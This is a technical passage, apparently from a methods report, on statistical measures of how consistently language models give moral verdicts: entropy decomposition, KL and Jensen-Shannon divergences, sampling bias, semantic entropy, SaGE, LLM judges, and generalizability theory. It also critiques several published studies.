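The entropy of the pooled verdicts is the average entropy within wordings plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between wordings. The table applies this decomposition to the two models that were asked whether Dana should report her colleague (own calculation).

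| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the pooled verdicts | 0.981 bits | 0.981 bits |
| Average entropy within wordings | 0.469 bits | 0.977 bits |
| Divergence between wordings | 0.512 bits | 0.005 bits |

Both models answer yes 58% of the time, so their total entropies are equal. The divergence measures how much easier a verdict is to predict when you know which wording produced it. Knowing the wording removes about half of the uncertainty for model A and almost none for model B.

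The excess flip rate rests on a similar identity. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of disagreement between two pooled verdicts equals the average chance of disagreement within a wording plus a term for the spread between wordings. For model A, wording accounts for 63% of the chance of disagreement but 52% of the entropy (own calculation). Both figures are correct, so a claim that "wording explains half the instability" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

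Researchers also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare models with each other. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) measured how emotional content shifted several models' moral ratings. The shifts differed more between models for negative emotions (an average divergence of 0.41) than for positive ones (0.32). *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) had three models give probabilities for the two options in each generated dilemma, and kept the 196 dilemmas with a divergence above 0.2. If two models gave an option 80% and the third gave it 20%, the divergence would be 0.25 bits (own calculation). This filter selects dilemmas on which the models disagree and rejects any on which all three are torn, because three identical 50–50 distributions have a divergence of zero.

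### MoralChoice

This way of measuring moral consistency goes back to a 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues, which introduced the MoralChoice dataset. The models it tested are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use its scenarios and measures.

Each scenario has a short context and two possible actions, at least one of which breaks one of ten common moral rules compiled by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not deceive". For the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent cases, then kept those for which most of three annotators agreed that one action was clearly better. For the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, they wrote 100 by hand, had an older OpenAI model generate 2,000 more in the same style, and selected from the results. No annotator confirmed that these were ambiguous, so the label rests on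 the researchers' own judgment. (The paper gives a total of 1,767 scenarios, but the two sets add up to 1,367.)

Every model saw each scenario in six question forms, made from three templates with the actions in either order. One template asked for A or B, another asked the model to repeat the action it preferred, and the "compare" template asked whether it preferred one action over the other, yes or no. At a temperature of 1, the researchers drew ten answers per form for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five for the low-ambiguity ones. They then calculated four quantities:

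- *Action likelihood* is their name for the verdict distribution, here under one question form.
- *Marginal action entropy* is the entropy after averaging the likelihoods over the six forms.
- *Question-form-specific action entropy* (QF-E) is the average of the six separate entropies.
- *Question-form consistency* (QF-C) is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the forms.

By the identity above, marginal action entropy equals QF-E plus (1 − QF-C). Scherrer and colleagues use QF-E and QF-C to diagnose why a model's marginal entropy is high. They call a model uncertain if its QF-E is above 0.7, roughly an 80–20 split, and inconsistent if its QF-C is below 0.6. By these standards, model A (QF-E 0.47, QF-C 0.49) is certain but inconsistent, while model B (QF-E 0.98, QF-C 0.995) is consistent but uncertain.

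In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action with high probability, but six of the smallest had a high marginal entropy. Three of these, all old OpenAI models, resembled model A. They were fairly certain under each form of the question but reversed their choice when the order of the options or the template changed. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, resembled model B and were uncertain under every form.

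In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, as Scherrer and colleagues had expected. But seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average marginal entropy of only about 0.7. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between their action likelihoods. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences led to this agreement, but did not test this.

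The two thresholds are not independent. The marginal entropy of a choice between two actions is the sum of QF-E and the divergence, and it cannot exceed 1 bit. A model with a QF-E above 0.7 must therefore have a divergence below 0.3, and so a QF-C above 0.7. This means no model can count as both uncertain and inconsistent. The finding that the Google and BigScience models were "consistent" follows from their uncertainty and is not evidence that their answers were robust to changes in question form.

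A single question form can also lower QF-C sharply. If a model always chooses one action under five forms and always the opposite action under the sixth, its QF-C is 0.35 (own calculation), well below the threshold. The compare template could easily produce this result. A respondent who considers both actions equally bad can sensibly answer no to "do you prefer the first?" and no again when the order of the actions is swapped, but the scoring counts these answers as preferences for opposite actions. This is most likely in the high-ambiguity scenarios, where indifference is reasonable.

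Refusals distort the measures too. The prompts told models not to refuse, and the researchers left out invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer under a form, they set its action likelihood to 0.5, which counts as a full bit of uncertainty. A model that always refused would get the same scores as one that chose at random.

Some later work uses the same scenarios without calculating entropies. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places irrelevant text before each scenario and asks only for A or B, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* counts how often verdicts flip when the options swap places. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) kept the name "marginal action entropy" but calculated it from repeated queries, so it captures only the uncertainty within one wording,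 not the part due to changes of form. They checked paraphrases separately and discarded every question on which any of their four models was inconsistent, which left 145 of 300.

### Scores based on Kullback-Leibler divergence

A researcher can also compare each rewording directly with the original, rather than with the pool, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure is asymmetric, so its value depends on which distribution comes first in the formula, as *P*. If a model answers yes 50% of the time under one wording and 99% under another, the divergence is 2.33 bits with the 50% distribution as *P* and 0.92 bits with the 99% distribution as *P* (own calculation). The researcher has to choose the order, and often neither wording is the obvious standard.

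The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(*P*‖*Q*), can be infinite even when two sets of answers hardly differ. Suppose the original wording gets nine yeses and one no, and the rewording gets ten yeses. With the original as *P*, the divergence is infinite because the formula divides by the rewording's share of noes, which is zero. In the other direction it is 0.15 bits. Analysts usually avoid the infinity by replacing the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Here, 0.001 gives 0.53 bits and 0.000001 gives 1.52. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same answers is 0.05 bits (own calculations). It is always finite because it compares each wording's answers with the pool of both, which contains every verdict that occurs under either wording.

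In 2026, Liang introduced a score of this kind called Moral Consistency Variance (MCV). It is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model's baseline distribution over two options and its distributions under reworded prompts, not a variance as the name suggests. The pilot used 50 synthetic dilemmas, each with five "wrappers" that changed the surrounding prompt but not the scenario or the options. In a hand check of 20 pairs, the facts and options were always intact, though the emphasis may have shifted.

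| Model | MCV | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning | 0.0014 | 0% |
| grok-4-fast-non-reasoning | 0.0022 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 0.0059 | 29.2% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.0227 | 1.2% |

Gemini's MCV is about four times that of SmolLM2, a tiny open model, but SmolLM2's verdicts flipped 24 times as often. This is probably because the two models' probabilities lie in different ranges. Kullback-Leibler divergence is very sensitive to changes near certainty. A drop from 99% to 95% produces a divergence about five times as large as a drop from 52% to 47% (own calculation), but only the second drop changes which verdict is more probable. If SmolLM2 was close to evenly split on many dilemmas, tiny shifts would have been enough to flip its verdicts.

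Liang concludes that MCV can reveal instability that categorical agreement would miss. The Gemini result supports this, but the ranking would mislead anyone who wanted advice from these models. A user would hardly notice a drop from 99% to 95%. A model near 50% gives unreliable advice even if the wording has no effect, and MCV doesn't capture this because it measures only the change between prompts. Liang also reports flip rates and Jensen-Shannon divergences, which seems wise because MCV's sensitivity is so uneven.

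### Too few answers make a model look certain

All these formulas assume that the probabilities are known. When a researcher uses verdict shares from a small sample instead, the entropy comes out too low on average. At the extreme, a sample of one always has an entropy of zero. In larger samples, rare verdicts are often missing, and the observed split is by chance more often too uneven than too even.

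For *n* answers and *K* verdicts that really can occur, the average shortfall is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva posed 200 of their dilemmas fifteen times each and allowed five verdicts. If all five can occur, the formula gives an entropy shortfall of 4/30, or 0.133 nats, which is 0.08 on the normalised scale. By exact calculation, a model that chooses each of the five with equal probability would score 0.91 on average instead of 1 (own calculations).

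Few real dilemmas produce answers spread over five verdicts. Suppose a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and a single alternative 5% of the time. Its true normalised entropy is 0.123, but the average estimate from fifteen answers is 0.100. In 46% of such samples, all fifteen answers agree and the estimate is zero (own calculation). An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model is certain.

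Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report mean normalised entropies of 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. They describe no correction for sample size, so the true means are probably somewhat higher. The order of the models is more reliable, because the bias is in the same direction for all four and the separate three-run test produced the same order.

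The bias matters more when a researcher mixes methods. For most of its models, *Beyond Sycophancy* calculated entropy from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible ratings, which involves no sampling. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it used 20 samples. If Claude's ratings were spread over three points of the scale, the sampling alone would lower its normalised entropy by about 0.03 (own calculation) and make Claude look slightly more certain than the other models.

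Estimates of the Jensen-Shannon divergence err in the opposite direction and come out too high. The pooled entropy is estimated from more answers than the entropy of any single wording, so it is underestimated less, and the difference between them grows. With ten answers per wording, model A's estimated divergence would average about 0.59 bits instead of 0.51. Model B's would average about 0.07 instead of 0.005, fourteen times the true value. In MoralChoice, a model that chose at random under every form would have a true QF-C of 1, but would score about 0.86 with five answers per form and 0.94 with ten (own calculations). Comparing QF-C between the low- and high-ambiguity scenarios is risky because the number of answers differs.

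A common remedy, the Miller-Madow correction, adds back the estimated shortfall, using the number of distinct verdicts observed as *K*. For a sample of thirteen answers one way and two the other, it raises the normalised entropy from 0.244 to 0.265 (own calculation). For a unanimous sample, which contains only one distinct verdict, the estimate stays at zero. No correction can remove the bias completely, because an unbiased estimate from *n* answers exists only for polynomials in the probabilities of degree *n* or less, and entropy involves a logarithm. The squared difference between two rates of answering yes is such a polynomial, which is a good reason to prefer it when there are only a few answers per wording.

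Researchers who want to report a divergence anyway can shuffle the verdicts among the wordings of the same dilemma many times and recalculate the divergence each time. The average of the shuffled values is the divergence to expect if the wording made no difference.

### What entropy and flip rates each hide

Entropy and divergence can reveal changes that don't alter the most common verdict. If a model answers yes 95% of the time under one wording and 55% under another, its most common verdict is still yes, but the divergence between the two distributions is 0.17 bits and the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.99 bits (own calculation). High entropy is a useful warning because it is associated with more flips under later edits.

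With more than two verdicts, entropy also reflects how the minority answers are distributed. One model might blame the narrator 60% of the time and the other party 40%, while another blames the narrator 60% of the time and gives each of four other verdicts 10% of the time. In both cases, 40% of answers differ from the most common verdict, but the entropies are 0.97 and 1.77 bits (own calculation). The second model's entropy is higher because its minority answers are spread evenly over four verdicts, with no clear alternative to blaming the narrator.

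Entropy calculated over verdicts on different questions can expose a model that earns a perfect flip rate by always giving the same answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated it this way for their 25 judges after a reviewer raised the problem. The lowest value for any judge on any task was 0.88 bits, compared with 0 for a judge that always gives the same label. High entropy is reassuring here because the questions differ, but it would indicate inconsistency if the verdicts were all on the same question.

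Entropy is the same whether a model answers yes 90% or 10% of the time, so a rewording that reverses the model's advice can leave its entropy unchanged. Comparing entropies before and after a rewording therefore doesn't test consistency. The divergence does detect the reversal, but it gives every pair of verdicts the same weight. Flip rates can be broken down by which verdict changed into which. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sorted their flips by what they meant for the narrator and found that 58% of flips under edits to the story moved the narrator from blamed to not blamed or the reverse. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen. The remaining flips changed only whether somebody else shared the narrator's blame or lack of it.

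A flip rate is also easier to estimate and explain. With many dilemmas, one answer per wording is enough to estimate it, whereas estimating entropy requires repeated answers to the same wording. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice will understand "asking again would change the answer one time in ten" more easily than "0.29 bits".

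## Scoring consistency in free-form moral answers

Flip rates, agreement coefficients and entropy can be computed only when verdicts fall into categories. But chatbots usually answer requests for advice with a paragraph that includes reasons and conditions. To score such answers, a researcher has to decide which differences between two texts count as a change of verdict.

Suppose a model gives these five replies when asked whether Dana should report her colleague (the replies are invented):

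1. "Yes, Dana should report him."
2. "She ought to report her colleague."
3. "She should report him, because false claims are theft."
4. "She should report him, or she may get the blame later."
5. "She should report him, but warn him first."

All five of the first model's answers tell Dana to report him. A second model replies "She should report him" three times and "She should not report him" twice. A measure of verdict consistency should score the first model higher, but some published methods would score the second higher.

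### Sorting replies by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy* in 2023 to estimate a model's uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each prompt and used a smaller model, trained to recognise entailment, to group them, putting two answers in the same cluster if each entailed the other. It then calculated the entropy over the clusters. One can estimate a cluster's probability as its share of the answers.

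"She should report him" and "She ought to report him" count as one answer, so a model does not lose points for varying its wording.

The two-way test works less well when answers contain reasons. Reply 3 entails reply 1, because if Dana should report him because of theft, she should report him. Reply 1 does not entail reply 3, since it gives no reason. The same is true of replies 4 and 5, so the first model's answers form four clusters, one with two replies and three with one each. Their semantic entropy is 1.92 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five answers. The second model's replies form two clusters and have an entropy of 0.97 bits (own calculation). The model that gave the same advice every time therefore appears about twice as inconsistent as the one that split three to two.

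Hedged answers cause a different problem, because the entropy can depend on the order in which the software processes them. For example, three answers might be "She should report him", "She should probably report him" and "She should probably report him, though silence would be understandable". An entailment model might classify the first two as equivalent, and also the last two, but not the first and last. If the software compares each new answer with the first member of a cluster, starting from the middle answer gives one cluster and an entropy of 0, while starting from the plain one gives two clusters and 0.92 bits (own calculation).

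A looser rule could group any two answers that do not contradict each other, which would put all five of the first model's replies together. But "It depends on whether he will pay the money back" contradicts neither a yes nor a no, so it could go in either group or cause the two groups to merge.

These difficulties matter less for the short factual questions on which researchers often use semantic entropy. Even there, it measures only uncertainty. *The Confidence Manifold* tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the models often repeated a misconception with confidence. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance.

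In a 2025 experiment on moral questions, Carro and colleagues avoided clustering by calculating entropy over the possible actions. They gave each model every scenario six times and asked for replies of at most 50 words. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. Two replies that she should stop would count as the same answer even if they gave different reasons. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most consistent on average, with GPT-4o close behind and o3 more variable. The prompt told the models to take a clear stance and avoid neutrality, which removed most of the hedging from their answers.

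### Comparing the rules behind the answers

Bonagiri and colleagues compare the principles that answers seem to rest on. They call each principle a *rule of thumb*, defined in the prompt that generates it as a fundamental judgment about right and wrong behaviour. A rule should contain a judgment ("you should") and an action ("give money to the poor"), and make sense without the original question. They define a model as morally consistent if it follows equivalent rules in situations with similar meanings.

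Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE) scores how consistently a model answers paraphrases of the same moral question. The target model first answers every question in a paraphrase set. Vicuna-13B, which also wrote the paraphrases, takes each question with its answer and generates the rule the answer seems to follow. Another model converts each rule into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and combine the similarities into one score.

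Vicuna infers the rules from the target model's answers, and the target model may never have used them. In the prompt's worked example, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle, the answer is "It is never worth it", and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." Someone who has no view about cowardice could give the same answer because losing battles waste lives. The rule also lacks the "should" that the definition requires. If Vicuna interprets two identical answers differently, the target model's consistency score falls. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule-writing step can itself be inconsistent, but expect the effect to be minor.

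Comparing rules also changes what the score measures. Replies 3 and 4 give Dana the same advice, but one appeals to theft and the other to her own safety, so they would probably produce different rules. This difference is reasonable to detect when testing whether a model reasons from stable principles, but it is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a change of verdict, because a person can hold both reasons and mention only one at a time.

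### Testing the formula

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the texts of answers *i* and *j*, and *n* the number of answers. SaGE gives each answer a weight according to how similar it is to the whole set:

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_j s_{kj}}$$

The published score is then

$$\text{SaGE}=1-\frac{\lambda}{\log n}\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}}{n(n-1)}$$

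This formula cannot be right. It lacks the minus sign that entropy normally has in front of the sum because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Five identical answers should score 1 for perfect consistency, but they score 2.25 with the formula as written and −0.25 with the minus sign restored (own calculation). The more serious fault is that λ grows with similarity, so the corrected formula subtracts more when the answers are more alike.

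In an earlier workshop paper, Bonagiri and colleagues used cosine distance (one minus the similarity) for both the weights and the scaling factor. That version makes sense because identical answers have an average distance of zero, so nothing is subtracted. The workshop formula does not divide by log *n*, as the later paper does. Adding that step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, provided no similarity is negative.

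To see what the entropy contributes, suppose four of five answers are identical and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Four of the ten pairs are 0.8 apart and the other six are 0 apart, so the average distance is 0.32. The table shows the score under several versions of the formula, calculated for this report.

| Version | Entropy ÷ log *n* | Multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
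| Later paper, as printed | 0.976 | 0.93 (similarity) | 1.907 |
| Later paper, minus sign restored | 0.976 | 0.93 (similarity) | 0.093 |
| Workshop paper, divided by log *n* | 0.861 | 0.32 (distance) | 0.724 |
| Weights by similarity, scaling by distance | 0.976 | 0.32 (distance) | 0.688 |
| No entropy at all | – | 0.32 (distance) | 0.680 |

In the versions of SaGE that behave sensibly, the score is close to one minus the average distance, so it can usually be read as the average similarity. The entropy makes the most difference in the workshop version, where the one answer that differs from the rest carries half the total weight and this uneven weighting lowers the entropy. If the answers split three to two instead, with the same similarity of 0.2 between the groups, the workshop version gives 0.526 and the plain average gives 0.520 (own calculation).

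The meaning of the published scores also depends on whether the program divided by log *n*. If it did, a score of 0.68 means an average similarity of about 0.68. If it followed the workshop formula literally, with ten answers and natural logarithms, the same score means an average similarity of about 0.86 (own calculation). Researchers comparing new models with the published scores should therefore use the calculation in the released code rather than the one in either paper.

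### When opposite verdicts look alike

"Dana should report him" and "Dana should not report him" share a topic and nearly all their words. An embedding that mostly captures topic will place them close together, although they are opposite verdicts. Bonagiri and colleagues used an embedding model trained on pairs of sentences that entail or contradict each other, which may help separate such verdicts. They concede that some limitations of their language tools will affect the score, but they do not test negation separately.

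An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the embedding gives the two opposite sentences a similarity of 0.8. The second model, which split three to two, would then score 0.88 under the workshop formula divided by log *n*. A model that always tells Dana to report him but gives a different reason each time, with a similarity of 0.6 between any two replies, would score 0.60 (own calculations). The model that contradicts itself would again score higher. Semantic entropy ranks the models in the wrong order because it separates answers that share a verdict, and an embedding can also do so by merging answers with different verdicts.

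Converting answers to rules may make opposite verdicts easier or harder to tell apart. "You should report theft at work" and "You should protect a colleague in need" are easier to tell apart than two sentences that differ by one "not". But a vague rule such as "Honesty matters, and so does compassion" could fit both verdicts. To test the program directly, researchers could give it pairs of answers with opposite verdicts and nearly identical wording, and check whether they score lower than pairs with the same verdict and different wording.

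### Scores for eleven models

Bonagiri and colleagues calculated SaGE for eleven models, all from 2023 or earlier, both on the answers and on the rules inferred from them. For comparison, the table also gives the BERTScore similarity of the answers.

| Model | SaGE on answers | SaGE on rules | BERTScore on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.243 | 0.252 | 0.355 |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.263 | 0.268 | 0.369 |
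| OPT-2.7b | 0.277 | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.385 |
| OPT-13b | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.412 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.362 | 0.452 | 0.564 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.405 | 0.407 | 0.499 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.648 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 | 0.613 |

The SaGE paper concludes from its highest score, 0.681, that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. Bonagiri (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, repeats this figure as the main result. But 0.681 comes from comparing answers, while the case for SaGE is based on comparing rules. When rules are compared, the highest score is 0.575, and GPT-4 drops from second place to fifth. Which model looks most consistent therefore depends on whether answers or rules are compared.

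The order of the two GPT models is doubtful. The workshop paper reports the same two answer scores with the model names swapped, which makes GPT-4 the most consistent model, at 0.681. The other answer metrics are swapped too, which suggests that the models are mislabelled in one of the papers.

The answers' score should also be compared with about 0.86 rather than 1. The workshop paper applied the score to the paraphrased questions themselves, which were supposed to have the same meaning, and got 0.860. Compared with that, the answers' score of 0.681 looks less alarming. Some of the remaining gap must come from differences in length, detail and reasons, which a user might not regard as inconsistency.

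Within the OPT family, larger models scored higher. These models had no training in following instructions, so their low scores may partly reflect off-topic replies. Replies that take no position lower the score even though they contain no moral judgment that could be inconsistent.

Bonagiri and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a human-written rule and told it to keep the rule in mind while answering. On 500 hand-picked questions, its score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. They take this as evidence that models can learn to follow rules consistently. But the main table lists 0.438 as GPT-4's rule score and 0.478 as GPT-3.5's, so the true gain may be smaller. Some gain would be expected anyway, because replies based on the same rule will probably resemble one another. The experiment does not show whether the verdicts became more stable.

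### Do people agree with SaGE?

To validate the score, Bonagiri and colleagues selected 500 items that called for a moral opinion. Annotators read pairs of answers and marked whether the two were equivalent in meaning. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.868). The researchers turned the marks for each question into a single number and correlated these numbers with each automatic metric.

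| Metric | Correlation, computed on answers | Correlation, computed on rules |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared runs of words) | 0.391 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE (overlap of words) | 0.459 | 0.476 |
| BERTScore | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| SaGE | 0.561 | 0.592 |

SaGE on rules correlates best with the human scores, but its lead over BERTScore is modest. Its correlation of 0.592 accounts for 35% of the variation in those scores, compared with 28% for BERTScore's 0.527. If the 500 items are independent, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.06 (own calculations). The margin for the difference should be smaller, since both metrics used the same items, but the paper reports no test of the difference.

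The comparison also leaves out the most informative baseline, the plain average of the same cosine similarities. SaGE differs from BERTScore in both the embedding model and the formula. Because the entropy barely changes the result, the improvement may come entirely from better embeddings. Bonagiri and colleagues credit the graph's structure, but their data cannot show which of the two is responsible.

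The human score is also hard to interpret. The paper assigns 1 to equivalent pairs of answers and 0 to the others, converts these marks into a probability distribution and takes its entropy. The most natural conversion is to divide each mark by the number of equivalent pairs. The entropy then equals the logarithm of that number, so going from one equivalent pair to two changes the entropy as much as going from five to ten. The score is undefined for a question on which no two answers match (own calculation).

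The workshop paper reports higher correlations for rules, at 0.696 for SaGE and 0.618 for BERTScore, based on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. But its correlations for answers match the later paper's to three decimals for all four metrics, even though the papers describe their samples differently. At least some of the figures were probably carried over from one paper to the other. Relying on the exact size of SaGE's advantage would be unwise until someone repeats the validation.

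Even a perfect replication would show only that SaGE tracks human judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing. The annotators were not asked whether the answers recommend the same action. They could reasonably have marked replies 3 and 4 as different in meaning, and a metric that matched their judgments would still mislead anyone measuring how often the advice changes.

### Having a second model read off the verdict

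The most direct solution is to extract the verdict from each reply and ignore the rest, which Huang calls transcription. The model under test writes a free-form answer, and a second model, the judge, records the course of action chosen in that answer without giving its own opinion of the dilemma. The researcher can then compute flip rates, kappa or entropy from the categorized verdicts as before.

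Huang used free text because models tend to favor particular answer words and positions on the page, which distorts yes/no tests. The experiment used twenty established dilemmas, each a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule, and twelve ways of asking for a decision. One of the twelve tells the model that it has to decide and asks it to describe what it would do without answering yes, no or a letter. The judge could record which option the answer chose or that it made no clear commitment.

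A Claude model and a GPT model served as judges and read 23,035 replies from recent models in 21 configurations. Both recorded the same committed verdict for 97.5% of the replies. The Claude judge declined to score 294 replies, all about two dilemmas involving a vet, and the GPT judge scored nearly all of these as committed. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 replies they both scored (kappa = 0.985).

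The two judges never recorded opposite verdicts. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a verdict at all. The 99.3% agreement rate understates how difficult this distinction was. Both judges found no commitment in 111 replies, and only one did in 159, so they agreed on just 41% of the replies that either considered uncommitted. The GPT judge labeled replies uncommitted about twice as often as the Claude judge did. Nearly half of the disagreements came from a single dilemma about an endowment (own calculations).

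Huang also found that changing the order of a judge's options or replacing its labels with neutral ones never reversed a committed verdict. Each judge read a sample of replies three times and gave the same label every time in over 99% of cases. Since two models could still make the same mistake, Huang labeled 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' labels. Huang's labels matched the Claude judge's in 87.9% of cases and the GPT judge's in 78.3%. Huang read 25 replies twice and gave the same label both times in 88% of cases, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement with the judges comes from ambiguity in the replies. Huang and a judge gave opposite verdicts on only one reply, and on a second reading Huang decided that the reply had not committed to a verdict.

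The transcribed verdicts also correlate with the models' numerical ratings of the same courses of action. Huang averaged each model's verdicts on each dilemma and compared the averages with that model's ratings. The median correlation was 0.87. The free-text answers thus rank the dilemmas in much the same order as the ratings do, but averages over dozens of replies don't show how much individual replies vary.

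These high agreement rates measure how reliably the judges read the models' answers, not how consistent those answers are. A judge could record every answer correctly even if the model's verdict changed on every second draw. The rates do show that, under these conditions, the judge adds almost nothing to the flip rate.

Less favourable conditions can change that. Suppose a judge misreads a yes as a no, or the reverse, in a random share *e* of replies. A perfectly consistent model will then have a flip rate of

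$$2e(1-e)$$

which is 9.5% if the judge errs one time in twenty. Subtracting a noise floor removes this part, provided that the same judge read the repeated answers. But the errors also blur the true difference between two wordings. If the model answers yes with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the excess flip rate shrinks from $(p_1-p_2)^2$ to

$$(1-2e)^2(p_1-p_2)^2$$

With *e* at 5%, it shrinks by 19% (own calculations). An unreliable judge therefore makes a model look noisier under resampling and less sensitive to wording than it is.

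Huang's replies were easy to record because the prompt required a choice between two actions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's classifier had far more trouble when models simply gave advice on forum quarrels, since advice often fits none of the predefined options. A model might tell Dana to speak to her colleague first and report him only if he refuses to repay the money. One judge might label this "report" and another "uncommitted", and neither would be clearly wrong.

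For ordinary advice, the result can depend on how researchers score replies that take no position. Suppose Dana asks a model whether to report her colleague, and it says yes in half of its replies and takes no position in the other half. The flip rate, or how often two replies give different verdicts, is zero if the researcher discards the uncommitted replies and 50% if "no commitment" counts as a verdict. The second figure is closer to what Dana would experience if she asked twice. Reporting the share of uncommitted replies beside it would show that the inconsistency is in whether the model takes a position.

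## Splitting verdict variance into sampling, wording and order

A verdict can change because of random sampling, the wording, the order in which the prompt lists the answers, or a combination of these. Comparing two wordings against a noise floor separates only the effect of wording from chance. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, handles several causes at once by estimating how much of the variance in a set of scores comes from each. Researchers can then use these estimates, called *variance components*, to predict how reliable a different design would be.

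### A verdict as a sum

Let *y* be 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. One can then write each verdict as

$$y=\mu+d_i+w_j+o_k+(dw)_{ij}+e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all verdicts, and $d_i$ is the rate of yes answers to dilemma *i* minus that average. The terms $w_j$ and $o_k$ are the corresponding differences for wording *j* and answer order *k*. The *interaction* $(dw)_{ij}$ is the further effect that wording *j* has on dilemma *i* in particular. The residual *e* is everything else, mostly sampling randomness. If these effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

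Dana's dilemma has five wordings and no variation in order. Model A answers yes 58% of the time overall, so the total variance of its verdicts is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. Its rate is 0.32 above the average under three wordings and 0.48 below it under the other two. The average of the squared differences is

$$\frac{3(0.32)^2+2(0.48)^2}{5}=0.1536$$

which is the variance due to wording. Under every wording, one verdict occurs 90% of the time and the other 10%, so sampling contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two parts add up to 0.2436. Model B has the same total, but only 0.0016 of it comes from wording and 0.242 from sampling (own calculations). Entropy can be divided between the same two sources, but variances are easier to extend to many factors.

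The 0.1536 comes from one dilemma, so it could reflect either a general effect of the wordings or an effect specific to Dana's case. Distinguishing the two requires several dilemmas.

### Fixed and random factors

The figure of 0.1536 is right if the researcher treats wording as a *fixed* factor, meaning that the five wordings tested are the only ones of interest. Usually they stand in for the many ways users might ask, which makes wording a *random* factor. To estimate the variance across all those ways, the researcher divides the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five and gets 0.192. Doubling this gives 0.384, model A's excess flip rate, because the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance (own calculations).

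Researchers normally treat answer order as a fixed effect, since two answers can appear in only two orders. They can test both orders and report the difference, or average over them so that the order effect cancels out.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to tests of language models under the name "total evaluation error". It treats test items and prompt wordings as random, and temperature and the choice of model as fixed, because researchers choose the latter two on purpose and rarely want to generalize to all possible models.

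Treating wording as random assumes that the wordings are interchangeable samples of the same question. Messing therefore requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning. A single wording that breaks these conditions can account for most of the variance. In his analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had counted those replies as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

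### No average effect, but a large interaction

Suppose a formal wording raises the rate of yes answers from 40% to 80% in Dana's dilemma and lowers it from 80% to 40% in a dilemma about breaking a promise. Both wordings average 60% across the two dilemmas, so the *main effect* of wording is zero. But each of the four rates is 20 points away from 60%, which gives an interaction variance of 0.2² = 0.04 (own calculation). A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that formality doesn't matter, although it changes the most likely advice in both dilemmas.

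This could easily happen with moral questions. If formal language makes a model follow rules more strictly, it will favour "yes" when a rule requires the act and "no" when a rule forbids it.

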